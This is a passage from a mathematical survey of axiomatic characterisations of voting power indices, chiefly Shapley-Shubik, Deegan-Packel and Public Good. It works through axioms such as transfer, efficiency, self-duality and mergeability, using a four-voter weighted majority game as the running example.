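Dubey proved uniqueness both for all simple games and for the smaller class in which any two winning coalitions have a member in common. The induction on minimal winning coalitions also works for the smaller class, because every coalition that wins in one of the simpler games it uses also wins in the original game. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* (2020) shows that the four axioms no longer single out one index when voters and outcomes can have more than two levels of approval. Transfer still reduces complicated games to games with a single minimal way of winning. As *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) explains, anonymity, efficiency and the null player property determine the index for these games when votes are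 yes or no. With more levels, these three axioms may not be enough, because voters who must give different degrees of support are not interchangeable.

### Adding winning coalitions to a game

Dubey, Einy and Haimanko restated transfer in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005). Suppose that a committee changes its rule so that some losing coalitions become winning. The restated axiom requires the change in each voter's power to depend only on which coalitions these are. If adding the same collection of winning coalitions turns $v'$ into $v$ and $w'$ into $w$, then

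$$f(v) - f(v') = f(w) - f(w').$$

This condition implies transfer. Going from $w$ to $v \vee w$ adds the coalitions that win in $v$ but not in $w$, and going from $v \wedge w$ to $v$ adds the same coalitions. The condition therefore gives $f(v \vee w) - f(w) = f(v) - f(v \wedge w)$, which rearranges to transfer.

For the converse, let adding the collection $D$ turn $v'$ into $v$ and $w'$ into $w$. Adding $D$ to $v' \wedge w'$ then gives $v \wedge w$. The union of $v'$ and $v \wedge w$ is $v$, while their intersection is $v' \wedge w'$, so transfer yields

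$$f(v) - f(v') = f(v \wedge w) - f(v' \wedge w').$$

The same argument with $w'$ and $w$ gives the same right-hand side, so the two changes in power are equal.

The four-voter game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] provides an example. It is formed from $u_{\{1,2\}}$, in which voters 1 and 2 decide together, by making {1, 3, 4} win as well. This adds only one winning coalition, since the whole committee was winning already. Making {1, 3, 4} win in $u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}$, in which everyone must agree, gives $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$. Each voter's Shapley-Shubik index changes by the same amount in both cases, but the changes in the Deegan-Packel index differ.

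| Index and starting game | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik, from $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | +1/12 | −1/4 | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| Shapley-Shubik, from $u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}$ | +1/12 | −1/4 | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| Deegan-Packel, from $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | −1/12 | −1/4 | +1/6 | +1/6 |
| Deegan-Packel, from $u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}$ | +1/12 | −1/4 | +1/12 | +1/12 |

### Is transfer a reasonable requirement?

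Malawski (2002), in *Equity properties of the Shapley value as a power index*, objected that transfer is mathematically convenient but has "no natural interpretation". Felsenthal and Machover call it "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue that only persuasive axioms can justify the Shapley-Shubik index, and that stories about voters joining in random order cannot. If they are right, the objection to transfer is serious. They mean axioms for the Shapley value on all cooperative games, where additivity does have content. A defender of the index can use those axioms, but only by treating a voting rule as one of many games in which coalitions earn divisible amounts.

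Malawski wrote before the 2005 restatement, though *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* had already offered one in 2001. The restatement answers the complaint as he put it, because it describes a change that a real committee could make and limits how power may respond. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, calls it "conceptually clearer" than the original. Whether to accept the limit is a separate question that depends on what the index is meant to measure.

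Suppose that power is a matter of swings. If a single coalition $S$ becomes winning, all its proper subsets must be losing and all larger coalitions that contain it must be winning already. Each member $i$ of $S$ therefore gains exactly one swing, $S \setminus \{i\}$, and each outsider loses exactly one, $S$ itself. No other swing changes, whatever the rest of the game looks like. So any index that adds up swings, with a fixed weight for each, must satisfy transfer. The Shapley-Shubik index is of this kind, and so is the Banzhaf index. If $S$ has $s$ members, the Shapley-Shubik weights give

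$$\text{gain of each member} = \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}, \qquad \text{loss of each outsider} = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

In a committee of four, each member of a coalition of three gains 1/12 and the outsider loses 1/4, as in the table. The members' gains add up to the outsiders' losses.

Suppose instead that only minimal winning coalitions form and that their members share a prize. In $u_{\{1,2\}}$, voter 1 always shares with one partner. Once {1, 3, 4} can also win, voter 1 sometimes shares with two, so the expected share falls. Starting from unanimity, adding {1, 3, 4} reduces the number of partners from three to two, so voter 1's share rises. Someone who accepts this account of how coalitions form has a good reason to expect the two changes to differ, and the restatement gives them no reason to change their mind.

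Malawski's uniform transfer property appeals more obviously to fairness. It requires that when exactly one losing coalition becomes winning, all its members gain the same amount and all outsiders lose the same amount. It doesn't require these amounts to be equal across different starting games. Together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player property, it again singles out the Shapley-Shubik index, and the independence from the starting game that Dubey assumed then follows. The new axiom won't persuade anyone who prefers the Deegan-Packel index, since that index violates it too. Adding {1, 3, 4} to $u_{\{1,2\}}$ lowers voter 1's Deegan-Packel index but raises those of voters 3 and 4, the other two members of the added coalition.

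### How much efficiency is needed

Einy and Haimanko (2011), in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, show what remains open when efficiency is missing. They prove that transfer, anonymity and the null player property together force the form

$$f_i(v) = \sum_{S \in \eta_i(v)} p_{|S|},$$

where $\eta_i(v)$ is again the set of swings for $i$. Each swing counts with a weight that depends only on its size, and the same weights apply to every voter and every game. With $n$ voters there are $n$ weights, $p_0, \dots, p_{n-1}$, which the three axioms leave free. In the four-voter game, voter 1 gets $p_1 + 3p_2 + p_3$, voter 2 gets $p_1 + 2p_2$, and voters 3 and 4 get $p_2$ each.

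Efficiency fixes all the weights, and it needs very few games to do so. Take the rule under which any coalition with more than $s$ members wins. A voter's swings are the coalitions of exactly $s$ other voters, so each voter's number is $\binom{n-1}{s} p_s$. Efficiency and anonymity make it $1/n$, and so

$$p_s = \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{s}} = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the weight in the Shapley-Shubik formula. With four voters, efficiency has to hold only in the four games in which any one, any two, any three or all four can pass a proposal.

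Einy and Haimanko replace efficiency with a weaker axiom, gain-loss, which requires that if some voter has more power in $v$ than in $w$, some other voter has less. The axiom does not specify who loses power or how much. They avoid efficiency because fixing total power is harmless when comparing voters within one game but may distort comparisons of the same voter's power across games.

The proof uses the same symmetric games. Anonymity gives all voters in each game the same value. If this value were higher in one game than in another, everyone would gain by moving to it and nobody would lose, which the gain-loss axiom forbids. The value must therefore be the same in all $n$ games, which fixes the ratios between the weights. The axioms leave a common factor undetermined, so they characterise all multiples of the Shapley-Shubik index, including zero and negative ones.

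To fix the factor, Einy and Haimanko strengthen the null player property to the dummy axiom. A dummy in a simple game is either a null player, who must get 0, or a dictator, who decides every question alone and must get 1. When there is a dictator, every other voter is a null player, so the dummy axiom amounts to efficiency for the $n$ dictator games. Gain-loss, together with transfer and symmetry, then extends the total of 1 to all other games. In this version, symmetry is enough in place of anonymity.

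Gain-loss is weaker than efficiency, but it still rules out one of the comparisons that critics of efficiency most want to make. Felsenthal and Machover argue that, intuitively, a member of a committee of a given size has a different amount of absolute power under unanimity than under majority rule. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each of the $n$ members $1/n$ under both rules. Gain-loss and symmetry also require each member's power to be the same under both, since otherwise switching from one rule to the other in some direction would raise everyone's power at once, which gain-loss forbids. Anyone who rejects efficiency for this reason should therefore reject gain-loss too.

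### Self-duality and transfer without veto players

A different way to weaken the axioms is to apply transfer to fewer games. Takaaki Abe's *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* does this with the help of the dual game. In the dual $d_v$ of a simple game $v$, a coalition wins exactly when it can block proposals in $v$, which means that the voters outside it are losing:

$$d_v(S) = 1 - v(N \setminus S).$$

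In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], the minimal coalitions that can block a proposal are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. These are the minimal winning coalitions of the dual, which is therefore the weighted majority game [3; 3, 2, 1, 1]. Taking the dual again gives back the original game.

An index satisfies self-duality if every voter has the same power in a game and in its dual. The Shapley-Shubik index does, because the pivotal voter in any order is also pivotal in the dual when the order is reversed. If voter $i$ turns a losing group into a winning one in $v$, then the voters who come after $i$ can block with $i$ but not without $i$. In *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, Kurz and Napel (2018) describe pivotality in a way that covers both securing the required majority and making it impossible. By the inclusion-exclusion formula, voter 1 gets 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 in the dual, the same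 as in the original game.

Indices based on minimal winning coalitions can give very different results for passing and blocking. The Deegan-Packel index changes from (5/12, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6) in the original game to (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) in the dual. The Public Good index changes from (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) to (1/5, 2/5, 1/5, 1/5), so voter 2 replaces voter 1 as the most powerful.

A veto player is a voter who belongs to every winning coalition, as voter 1 does in the original game. Abe requires transfer only when neither $v$ nor $w$ has a veto player, and their union and intersection then have none either. This restriction excludes every unanimity game and leaves 113 of the 166 simple games with four voters. Together with efficiency, the null player property, symmetry and self-duality, the restricted axiom still characterises the Shapley-Shubik index.

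The example shows how this is possible. The dual of $u_{\{1,2\}}$ is the game in which voter 1 or voter 2 can pass a proposal alone. In the dual of $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$, any one of voters 1, 3 and 4 can. Neither has a veto player. Their intersection is [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], and in their union any of the four voters can act alone. The three shared axioms fix the index in all these games except the intersection, because all the voters who are not null players are symmetric. Transfer then gives the index of the intersection:

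$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0\right) + \left(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) - \left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right) = \left(\tfrac7{12}, \tfrac14, \tfrac1{12}, \tfrac1{12}\right).$$

Self-duality gives the same numbers for [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], to which the restricted axiom does not apply. In general, restricted transfer and the three shared axioms determine the index for every game without a veto player. If a game has a veto player who is not a dictator, its dual has no veto player, so self-duality determines the index. If the veto player is a dictator, efficiency and the null player property determine it.

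Abe proves that none of the five axioms is redundant for committees of at least three voters. For efficiency and the null player property, the counterexamples for Dubey's axioms also work here. For symmetry, he lets the voters arrive once in the order 1, 2, …, $n$ and once in reverse, and gives 1/2 to the pivotal voter each time. He uses both orders because a single order would violate self-duality. In a committee of four that requires unanimity, this index gives 1/2 each to voters 1 and 4 and nothing to the others, although all four are interchangeable.

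The two remaining examples change the Shapley-Shubik index in as few games as possible. Let $\tilde v$ be the game whose minimal winning coalitions consist of voter 1 and any one other voter. With four voters, the Shapley-Shubik index of $\tilde v$ is (3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12). In the first example, Abe replaces this with 1/4 for each voter and leaves all other games unchanged. Voter 1 is a veto player in $\tilde v$, so the change does not violate restricted transfer, and only self-duality fails. In the second example, he makes the same replacement in the dual of $\tilde v$ as well. Self-duality then holds again, but the dual has no veto player and restricted transfer fails.

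The case for self-duality depends on whether power means influence or a share of a prize. Felsenthal and Machover argue that yes and no votes count alike for influence, whereas only the winners who vote yes have a prize to share. Someone who thinks of power as influence therefore has reason to accept self-duality but little reason to accept efficiency, which Abe keeps in full, and the reverse holds for someone who thinks of power as a share of a prize.

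### Consistency when one voter is absent

Haimanko derives the Shapley-Shubik index from transfer, the dummy axiom and a condition about absent voters, without assuming efficiency or symmetry. Let $v$ be a game without a veto player, and let $T$ be the set of voters who are not null players. For a voter $j$ in $T$, let $v_{-j}$ be the game in which a coalition wins only if it would win in $v$ without $j$'s help. Voter $j$ becomes a null player, and the other voters can still pass proposals because $j$ had no veto. The absence of $j$ may strengthen or weaken another voter $i$, depending on which winning coalitions disappear. Haimanko requires $i$'s power to stay the same on average:

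$$f_i(v) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} f_i(v_{-j}).$$

If one voter, chosen at random, drops out, voter $i$'s expected power should equal $i$'s power before. This expectation includes the case in which $i$ drops out and has no power. The dual game [3; 3, 2, 1, 1] has no veto player and can serve as an example for the Shapley-Shubik index.

| Absent voter | Minimal winning coalitions left | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
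|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3}, {2, 4} | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | {1}, {2, 4} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 4 | {1}, {2, 3} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Average | | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The characterisation needs this condition in remarkably few games. For each set $T$ of two or more voters and each member $i$ of $T$, it is enough that the equation holds in one suitable game, which may be a different one for each $i$. The proof works upwards from small committees. Suppose that the axioms have already settled all games in which at most three voters matter. The table then gives voter 1 a power of 7/12 in [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], and the inclusion-exclusion formula for the same game gives

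$$\tfrac{7}{12} = 1 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 + f_1(u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}).$$

Voter 1's power in the unanimity game of the whole committee must therefore be 1/4. The same argument gives each of the other voters 1/4, which is the equal division that followed earlier from symmetry and efficiency.

The argument works only if the last term in the formula does not cancel. It does cancel in the game with minimal winning coalitions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, so the averaging equation for that game does not constrain the index on the unanimity game of all four voters. Haimanko therefore allows only games in which the term has a nonzero coefficient. To show that this restriction is necessary, he constructs an index for four voters that gives everyone 0 when all four must agree. This index satisfies transfer, the dummy axiom and the averaging equation for the game where the term cancels, but it is not the Shapley-Shubik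 index.

All three axioms are necessary. Giving 1 to every voter who can pass a proposal alone, and 0 to everyone else, satisfies transfer and the dummy axiom but not the averaging condition. Giving everyone 0 in every game violates only the dummy axiom. Haimanko's example that violates only transfer is the Shapley-Shubik index, changed to give everyone 0 in games that have a veto player but no null players.

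Haimanko aims to present the Shapley-Shubik index as a possible measure of influence by deriving the fixed total instead of assuming it. However, if the averaging condition holds for all voters in a game, adding up their equations shows that the total power in the game is the average of the totals with one voter absent. The dummy axiom sets the total to 1 when one voter decides alone, so by averaging it is also 1 in larger committees. For example, if three voters decide by majority and any one of them is absent, the other two must agree, so the condition gives both committees the same total. Someone who believes that three voters under majority rule have more influence in total than two voters who must agree will find the averaging condition no easier to accept than efficiency.

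## Two merging axioms: the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices

The two mergeability axioms take weighted averages of indices, whereas the transfer axiom adds and subtracts them. The mergeability axioms apply only to mergeable pairs of games, because averaging the indices of other pairs would contradict the null player property.

### Mergeable games

If $v$ and $w$ are mergeable, no minimal winning coalition of one contains a minimal winning coalition of the other. Every set contains itself, so the two games have no minimal winning coalition in common. Their union keeps all the minimal winning coalitions of both games and has no others:

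$$M(v \vee w) = M(v) \cup M(w).$$

To see why, let $S$ be a minimal winning coalition of $v$. It wins in the union, and its proper subsets lose in $v$. If one of them won in $w$, $S$ would contain a minimal winning coalition of $w$, which mergeability rules out. So $S$ is also minimal in the union. Conversely, a minimal winning coalition of the union wins in $v$ or in $w$. Its proper subsets lose in both, so it is minimal in the game where it wins.

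The unanimity games $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$ are not mergeable. Their union is $u_{\{1,2\}}$, because {1, 2} can win without voter 3. Voter 3 is a null player in the union but has an index of 1/3 in the second game, so any average of the two games' indices with positive weight on the second game would give a null player a positive index.

### The two axioms

Let $m(v)$ be the number of minimal winning coalitions of $v$, and let $\ell(v)$ be the sum of their sizes, which equals the total number of memberships $\sum_i |M_i(v)|$. For mergeable games $v$ and $w$, DP-mergeability requires

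$$f(v \vee w) = \frac{m(v)\,f(v) + m(w)\,f(w)}{m(v) + m(w)},$$

and PG-mergeability requires

$$f(v \vee w) = \frac{\ell(v)\,f(v) + \ell(w)\,f(w)}{\ell(v) + \ell(w)}.$$

In the four-voter game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], the two parts are $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$. Each has one minimal winning coalition, so DP-mergeability gives them equal weights. The coalitions have two and three members, so PG-mergeability gives them weights of 2/5 and 3/5.

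| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average with weights 1/2 and 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Average with weights 2/5 and 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The third row is the Deegan-Packel index and the fourth is the Public Good index.

The parts can also be larger games. In the Andalusian parliament of 2015, the largest party could form a majority with any one of the next three parties, and those three could form one without it. The three two-party majorities make up one game, and the unanimity game of the next three parties is the other. Both axioms give the largest party 1/2 in the first game, since it belongs to every pair and gets half of each, and 0 in the second. Weighting the two games by number of coalitions (3/4 and 1/4) gives the largest party 3/8 in the merged game.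 Weighting them by membership (6/9 and 3/9) gives it 1/3.

### Completing the two proofs

The induction on minimal winning coalitions has already shown that each set of four axioms allows at most one index. Both indices satisfy the three shared axioms, so only the mergeability axioms remain to be checked. Multiplying the Deegan-Packel formula by the number of minimal winning coalitions gives

$$m(v)\,DP_i(v) = \sum_{S \in M_i(v)} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

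If $v$ and $w$ are mergeable, $M_i(v \vee w)$ is the disjoint union of $M_i(v)$ and $M_i(w)$. The right-hand side for $v \vee w$ is therefore the sum of the right-hand sides for $v$ and $w$. Dividing by $m(v \vee w) = m(v) + m(w)$ gives DP-mergeability. The proof for the Public Good index is the same but starts from $\ell(v)\,PG_i(v) = |M_i(v)|$. This completes the proofs of both theorems.

One can also read the formulas off the axioms. Merging the unanimity games one after another gives

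$$f(v) = \frac{1}{m(v)} \sum_{S \in M(v)} f(u_S) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(v) = \frac{1}{\ell(v)} \sum_{S \in M(v)} |S|\, f(u_S),$$

depending on the axiom. The order of merging makes no difference, because the weight of a merged game is the sum of the weights of its parts. The three shared axioms give each member of $S$ the number $1/|S|$ in $u_S$, and substituting this produces the two indices.

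Under DP-mergeability, a minimal winning coalition has one point, which its members share. Under PG-mergeability, it has as many points as members, so each member gets a full point. If all the minimal winning coalitions of a game have the same size, the two sets of weights are equal and so are the indices. Freixas and Pons give an example with five voters, in which the minimal winning coalitions are all the groups of three except {3, 4, 5}. Under either index, voters 1 and 2 get 6/27 each and the other three get 5/27 each.

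### One axiom for every system of weights

Counting coalitions and counting members are only two ways to choose the weights. Let $h$ give every coalition $S$ a positive weight $h(S)$, and let $H(v)$ be the sum of the weights of the minimal winning coalitions of $v$. If the members of each coalition share its weight equally, and the results are divided by the total, voter $i$ gets

$$f^h_i(v) = \frac{1}{H(v)} \sum_{S \in M_i(v)} \frac{h(S)}{|S|}.$$

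Setting $h(S) = 1$ gives the Deegan-Packel index and $h(S) = |S|$ gives the Public Good index. For any other $h$, the sum on the right is again additive when games merge, so $f^h$ satisfies its own mergeability axiom:

$$f(v \vee w) = \frac{H(v)\,f(v) + H(w)\,f(w)}{H(v) + H(w)} \quad \text{for mergeable } v \text{ and } w.$$

The induction works as before, so at most one index satisfies this axiom together with the three shared ones. Whether one exists depends on $h$, because symmetry restricts the weights. Suppose that replacing voter $i$ in $S$ with voter $j$ gives $S'$. In the game whose only minimal winning coalitions are $S$ and $S'$, $i$ and $j$ are symmetric, but $f^h$ gives them values in the ratio $h(S) : h(S')$, so symmetry requires $h(S) = h(S')$. A series of such replacements leads from any coalition to any other of the same size, so an index can satisfy all four axioms only if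 $h$ depends only on coalition size. If symmetry is required only in unanimity games, however, every positive $h$ is possible again, because the uniqueness proof uses symmetry nowhere else.

This still leaves infinitely many parallel characterisations for committees of three or more voters. With $n$ voters, one can choose $n-2$ ratios between the weights of coalition sizes 1 to $n-1$. The weight of size $n$ never matters, because if the coalition of all voters is a minimal winning coalition, it is the only one.

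Freixas and Pons introduce an index that corresponds to $h(S) = 1/|S|$, on the grounds that small coalitions are easier to form and more stable. In the four-voter game it gives {1, 2} more weight than either classic index does.

| $h(S)$ | Weight of {1, 2} | Weight of {1, 3, 4} | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voters 3 and 4, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 3/5 | 2/5 | 13/30 | 3/10 | 2/15 |
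| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| $\lvert S\rvert$ | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The choice of weights can even reverse the order of two voters. In another of Freixas and Pons's games, the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. Voter 3 is ahead of voter 2 by 6/24 to 5/24 under the Deegan-Packel index and by 3/11 to 2/11 under the Public Good index. With $h(S) = 1/|S|$, voter 2 is ahead by 13/54 to 12/54. (Freixas and Pons's table repeats the Deegan-Packel values for the new index in this game, but their formula gives these numbers.)

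*An axiomated family of power indices for simple n-person games* (Packel and Deegan, 1980), the journal version of the work on varying probabilities, contains the idea behind this family. Packel and Deegan characterise their indices by axioms. In the present notation, coalition $S$ forms with probability $h(S)/H(v)$. The mergeability axiom for $h$ thus adds the condition that the odds between two coalitions are the same in every game in which both are minimal winning, whatever other coalitions can form.

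Packel and Deegan also characterise a dual family based on minimal blocking coalitions. A coalition can block proposals in the intersection of two games if it can block them in at least one of the two, so here the averages apply to intersections instead of unions. Weighting all minimal blocking coalitions equally gives the Deegan-Packel index of the dual game.

### Averaging compared with subtracting

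The indices of $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$ add up to (5/6, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3), which totals 2. DP-mergeability reduces the total to 1 by halving each number, while the transfer axiom does so by subtracting 1/4 from each. The subtracted term depends on how the minimal winning coalitions overlap, but the weights in the mergeability axioms don't.

Two games with four voters illustrate the difference. The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {3, 4} in the first game, and {1, 2} and {1, 3} in the second.

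| Minimal winning coalitions | Voter 2, Shapley-Shubik | Voter 2, Deegan-Packel | Voter 2, Public Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2} and {1, 3} | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The larger coalition {1, 2, 3} wins in both games, but voter 2 is critical in it only in the first, because {1, 3} loses in the first game and wins in the second. The Shapley-Shubik index takes this lost swing into account. The other two indices do not, because in each game there are two minimal winning coalitions, each with two members, and voter 2 belongs to one of them.

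Safokem turns this insensitivity into an axiom, the membership equivalence property. It requires voter $i$'s index value to stay the same when one minimal winning coalition is replaced by another of the same size and $i$ belongs to both or to neither. The Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices satisfy this axiom, but the Shapley-Shubik index violates it, as the table shows.

The minimal winning coalitions determine the whole game, so the Shapley-Shubik index needs no more information than the other two. Lange and Kóczy derive explicit formulas for the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices from the minimal winning coalitions alone. The relevant difference is whether an index uses the unions of these coalitions, as the inclusion-exclusion formula does. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues cite Manfred Holler and Stefan Napel's argument that larger coalitions should be left out because they contain redundant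 members. This is a good reason to give the redundant members no credit for such a coalition, but a weaker reason to ignore the coalition altogether. Its other members may still be critical, as voters 1 and 2 are in {1, 2, 3} in the first game.

### Is there a convincing reason for the weights?

According to Armijos-Toro and colleagues, Holler and Packel pointed out in 1983 that it is not easy to find a convincing story for when an axiom like theirs would apply. Armijos-Toro and colleagues call the mergeability axioms purely mathematical conditions, but offer a story of their own.

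In their story, a parliament decides a question by a majority of all its members, however many are present. The parliamentary groups cannot all attend at once, so the parliament holds several sub-votes with the same quota. In each sub-vote, groups that attend keep their full weight and absent groups have weight 0. Merging the sub-votes gives the full vote if every coalition that loses all the sub-votes also loses the full vote, and if the full vote has as many minimal winning coalitions as the sub-votes combined.

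The four-voter game fits this description. Only voters 1 and 2 attend the first sub-vote, [5; 3, 2, 0, 0], and only voters 1, 3 and 4 attend the second, [5; 3, 0, 1, 1]. Combining the weights gives [5; 3, 2, 1, 1]. Voters 2, 3 and 4 together cannot win either sub-vote, and in the full committee they have only 4 of the 5 votes needed.

The story gives a reason someone might combine games, which also makes it possible to state mergeability axioms for weighted majority games, but it does not justify the weights. If each sub-vote takes place once, the story gives no reason to count a sub-vote with three minimal winning coalitions three times as much as a sub-vote with only one, or to count each sub-vote in proportion to the total membership of its minimal winning coalitions.

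The weights have a simple explanation if one accepts an account of how coalitions form. Suppose that all the minimal winning coalitions of $v \vee w$ are equally likely. The one that forms then comes from $v$ with probability $m(v)/(m(v)+m(w))$, and in that case voter $i$'s expected share is $DP_i(v)$. DP-mergeability averages over the two cases. For the Public Good index, suppose that one of the $\ell(v)+\ell(w)$ memberships, rather than a coalition, is chosen at random. Voter $i$'s index is the probability that the chosen membership belongs to $i$, and PG-mergeability again averages over the two games. These explanations make the axioms intelligible but give them no independent support, since anyone who doubts that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely has the same reason to doubt DP-mergeability.

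Armijos-Toro and colleagues also adopt a reading that Annick Laruelle proposed in 1999, in which transfer and mergeability both describe how an index responds when a minimal winning coalition changes its status, so the choice of index depends on how important one thinks these coalitions are. The changes differ slightly, however. Suppose that {1, 2} loses its status in the four-voter game. Under the restated transfer axiom, {1, 2} can lose while {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} continue to win and become minimal. Under the mergeability axioms, {1, 2} disappears from the list of minimal winning coalitions without replacement, so the two larger coalitions also lose, leaving $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$.

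Adding a coalition $S$ to the list shows what the mergeability axioms require of such a change. If $v$ and $u_S$ are mergeable, DP-mergeability and the three shared axioms give

$$f_i(v \vee u_S) = \frac{m(v)}{m(v)+1}\,f_i(v) + \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{(m(v)+1)\,|S|} & \text{if } i \in S, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

All voters outside $S$ therefore lose the same proportion of their power, so the ratios between their index values do not change. PG-mergeability has the same consequence, with the proportion depending on the size of $S$. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, when a single losing coalition becomes winning, all voters outside it lose the same amount of power, so those with less power lose a larger proportion of it.

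Haradau and Napel (2007), in *The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index*, justify counting memberships without merging any games. They use a potential function, which assigns each game a number, and a voter's power is the amount by which that number falls when the voter leaves. If the potential of a simple game is its number of minimal winning coalitions, then when voter $i$ leaves, the coalitions that contain $i$ disappear and the others remain. The potential therefore falls by $|M_i(v)|$, which is the Public Good index before normalisation.

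The existence of a potential implies that contributions balance: voter $i$ loses as many memberships when voter $j$ leaves as $j$ loses when $i$ leaves, because both numbers count the minimal winning coalitions that contain both voters. In the four-voter game, voters 1 and 3 each lose one membership if the other leaves. This argument is easier to interpret than PG-mergeability, but it supports only the raw count of memberships, and dividing by the total is a separate step. Other authors use monotonicity conditions instead of merging.

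### A new voter joins

Safokem's doctoral thesis at the University of Yaoundé I replaces the merging of games with changes in the electorate. Suppose a new voter $k$ enters a committee and joins some of its minimal winning coalitions. Each coalition $S$ that $k$ joins becomes $S \cup \{k\}$, the rest stay the same, and no others appear. Safokem calls the new game a supplementation of the old one and states two axioms for supplementations.

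Supplementation invariance requires voter $i$'s number to stay the same if the new voter $k$ joins none of the minimal winning coalitions that contain $i$. Supplementation consistency requires the numbers of all the old voters to change in the same proportion. The four-voter game arises when voter 4 enters a committee of three and joins {1, 3} but not {1, 2}.

| Index | Before: voters 1, 2, 3 | After: voters 1, 2, 3, 4 |
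|---|---|---|
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5/12, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Public Good | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 |

Under the Deegan-Packel index, voter 2 keeps 1/4, and voter 4 takes all its power from voters 1 and 3, whose coalition it joined. Under the Public Good index, each of the three original voters loses a fifth of its power. The Shapley-Shubik index satisfies neither axiom. Under it, voter 2 gains power because the rival coalition now needs a third member.

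A third axiom concerns voters who merge into one. Safokem calls voters $i$ and $j$ independent if no minimal winning coalition contains both and if, for all minimal winning coalitions $S$ containing $i$ and $T$ containing $j$, neither $S \setminus \{i\}$ nor $T \setminus \{j\}$ contains the other. Merging independent voters leaves the number of minimal winning coalitions and their sizes unchanged. The axiom of non-profitable merging requires the merged voter's index value to be the sum of the two voters' previous values.

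Efficiency, non-profitable merging and supplementation invariance characterise the Deegan-Packel index on the class of simple games with a variable electorate. Replacing supplementation invariance with consistency gives the Public Good index. Neither set of axioms includes symmetry or the null player property. The null player property follows from efficiency and supplementation invariance. A null player who enters belongs to no minimal winning coalition, so the other players' values stay the same and the null player's value must be zero by efficiency.

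Non-profitable merging rules out some of the asymmetric indices that symmetry would rule out. Safokem shows this with an index that equals the Deegan-Packel index except in games with a single minimal winning coalition. If that coalition contains voter 1, voter 1 gets everything. This index satisfies efficiency and supplementation invariance but violates non-profitable merging.

The characterisation of the Deegan-Packel index is correct, although Safokem's proof has a gap. At one step it needs a voter who belongs to several minimal winning coalitions but not to the one under consideration. No such voter exists in the game with minimal winning coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3}, but the axioms still determine the index in this game. If voter 1 is split into two voters, one for each coalition, the four voters in the resulting game get 1/4 each, as Safokem proves for disjoint coalitions. Voter 1 therefore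 gets 1/2 by non-profitable merging. Voters 2 and 3 share the other half, and the following steps show that their shares are equal.

1. If a newcomer, voter 5, takes voter 2's place in {1, 2}, voter 5 inherits voter 2's number. To prove this, add a null player and merge it with voter 2.
2. Voter 2 can now take voter 3's place in {1, 3} without affecting voter 5. To prove this, let voter 2 join {1, 3} and then remove voter 3. Voter 5 is in the other coalition, so supplementation invariance applies to both changes.
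3. Finally, voter 3 takes voter 5's place and inherits the same number. The game is now the original one, so voter 3 has the number that voter 2 had at the start.

Within the family of indices $f^h$, the invariance axiom selects the Deegan-Packel index and the consistency axiom selects the Public Good index. Suppose the minimal winning coalitions are {1} and {2}, so that voters 1 and 2 each have 1/2, and voter 3 then joins {1}. Under invariance, voter 2 keeps 1/2, so {1, 3} also has 1/2 in total and the two coalitions have equal weight. Under consistency, voters 1 and 2 remain equal. Voters 2 and 3 must also be equal, because the same game results if we start with {2} and {3} and voter 1 joins {3}. Each voter therefore has 1/3, and {1, 3} has twice the weight of {2}.

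## Replacing efficiency: the Banzhaf index

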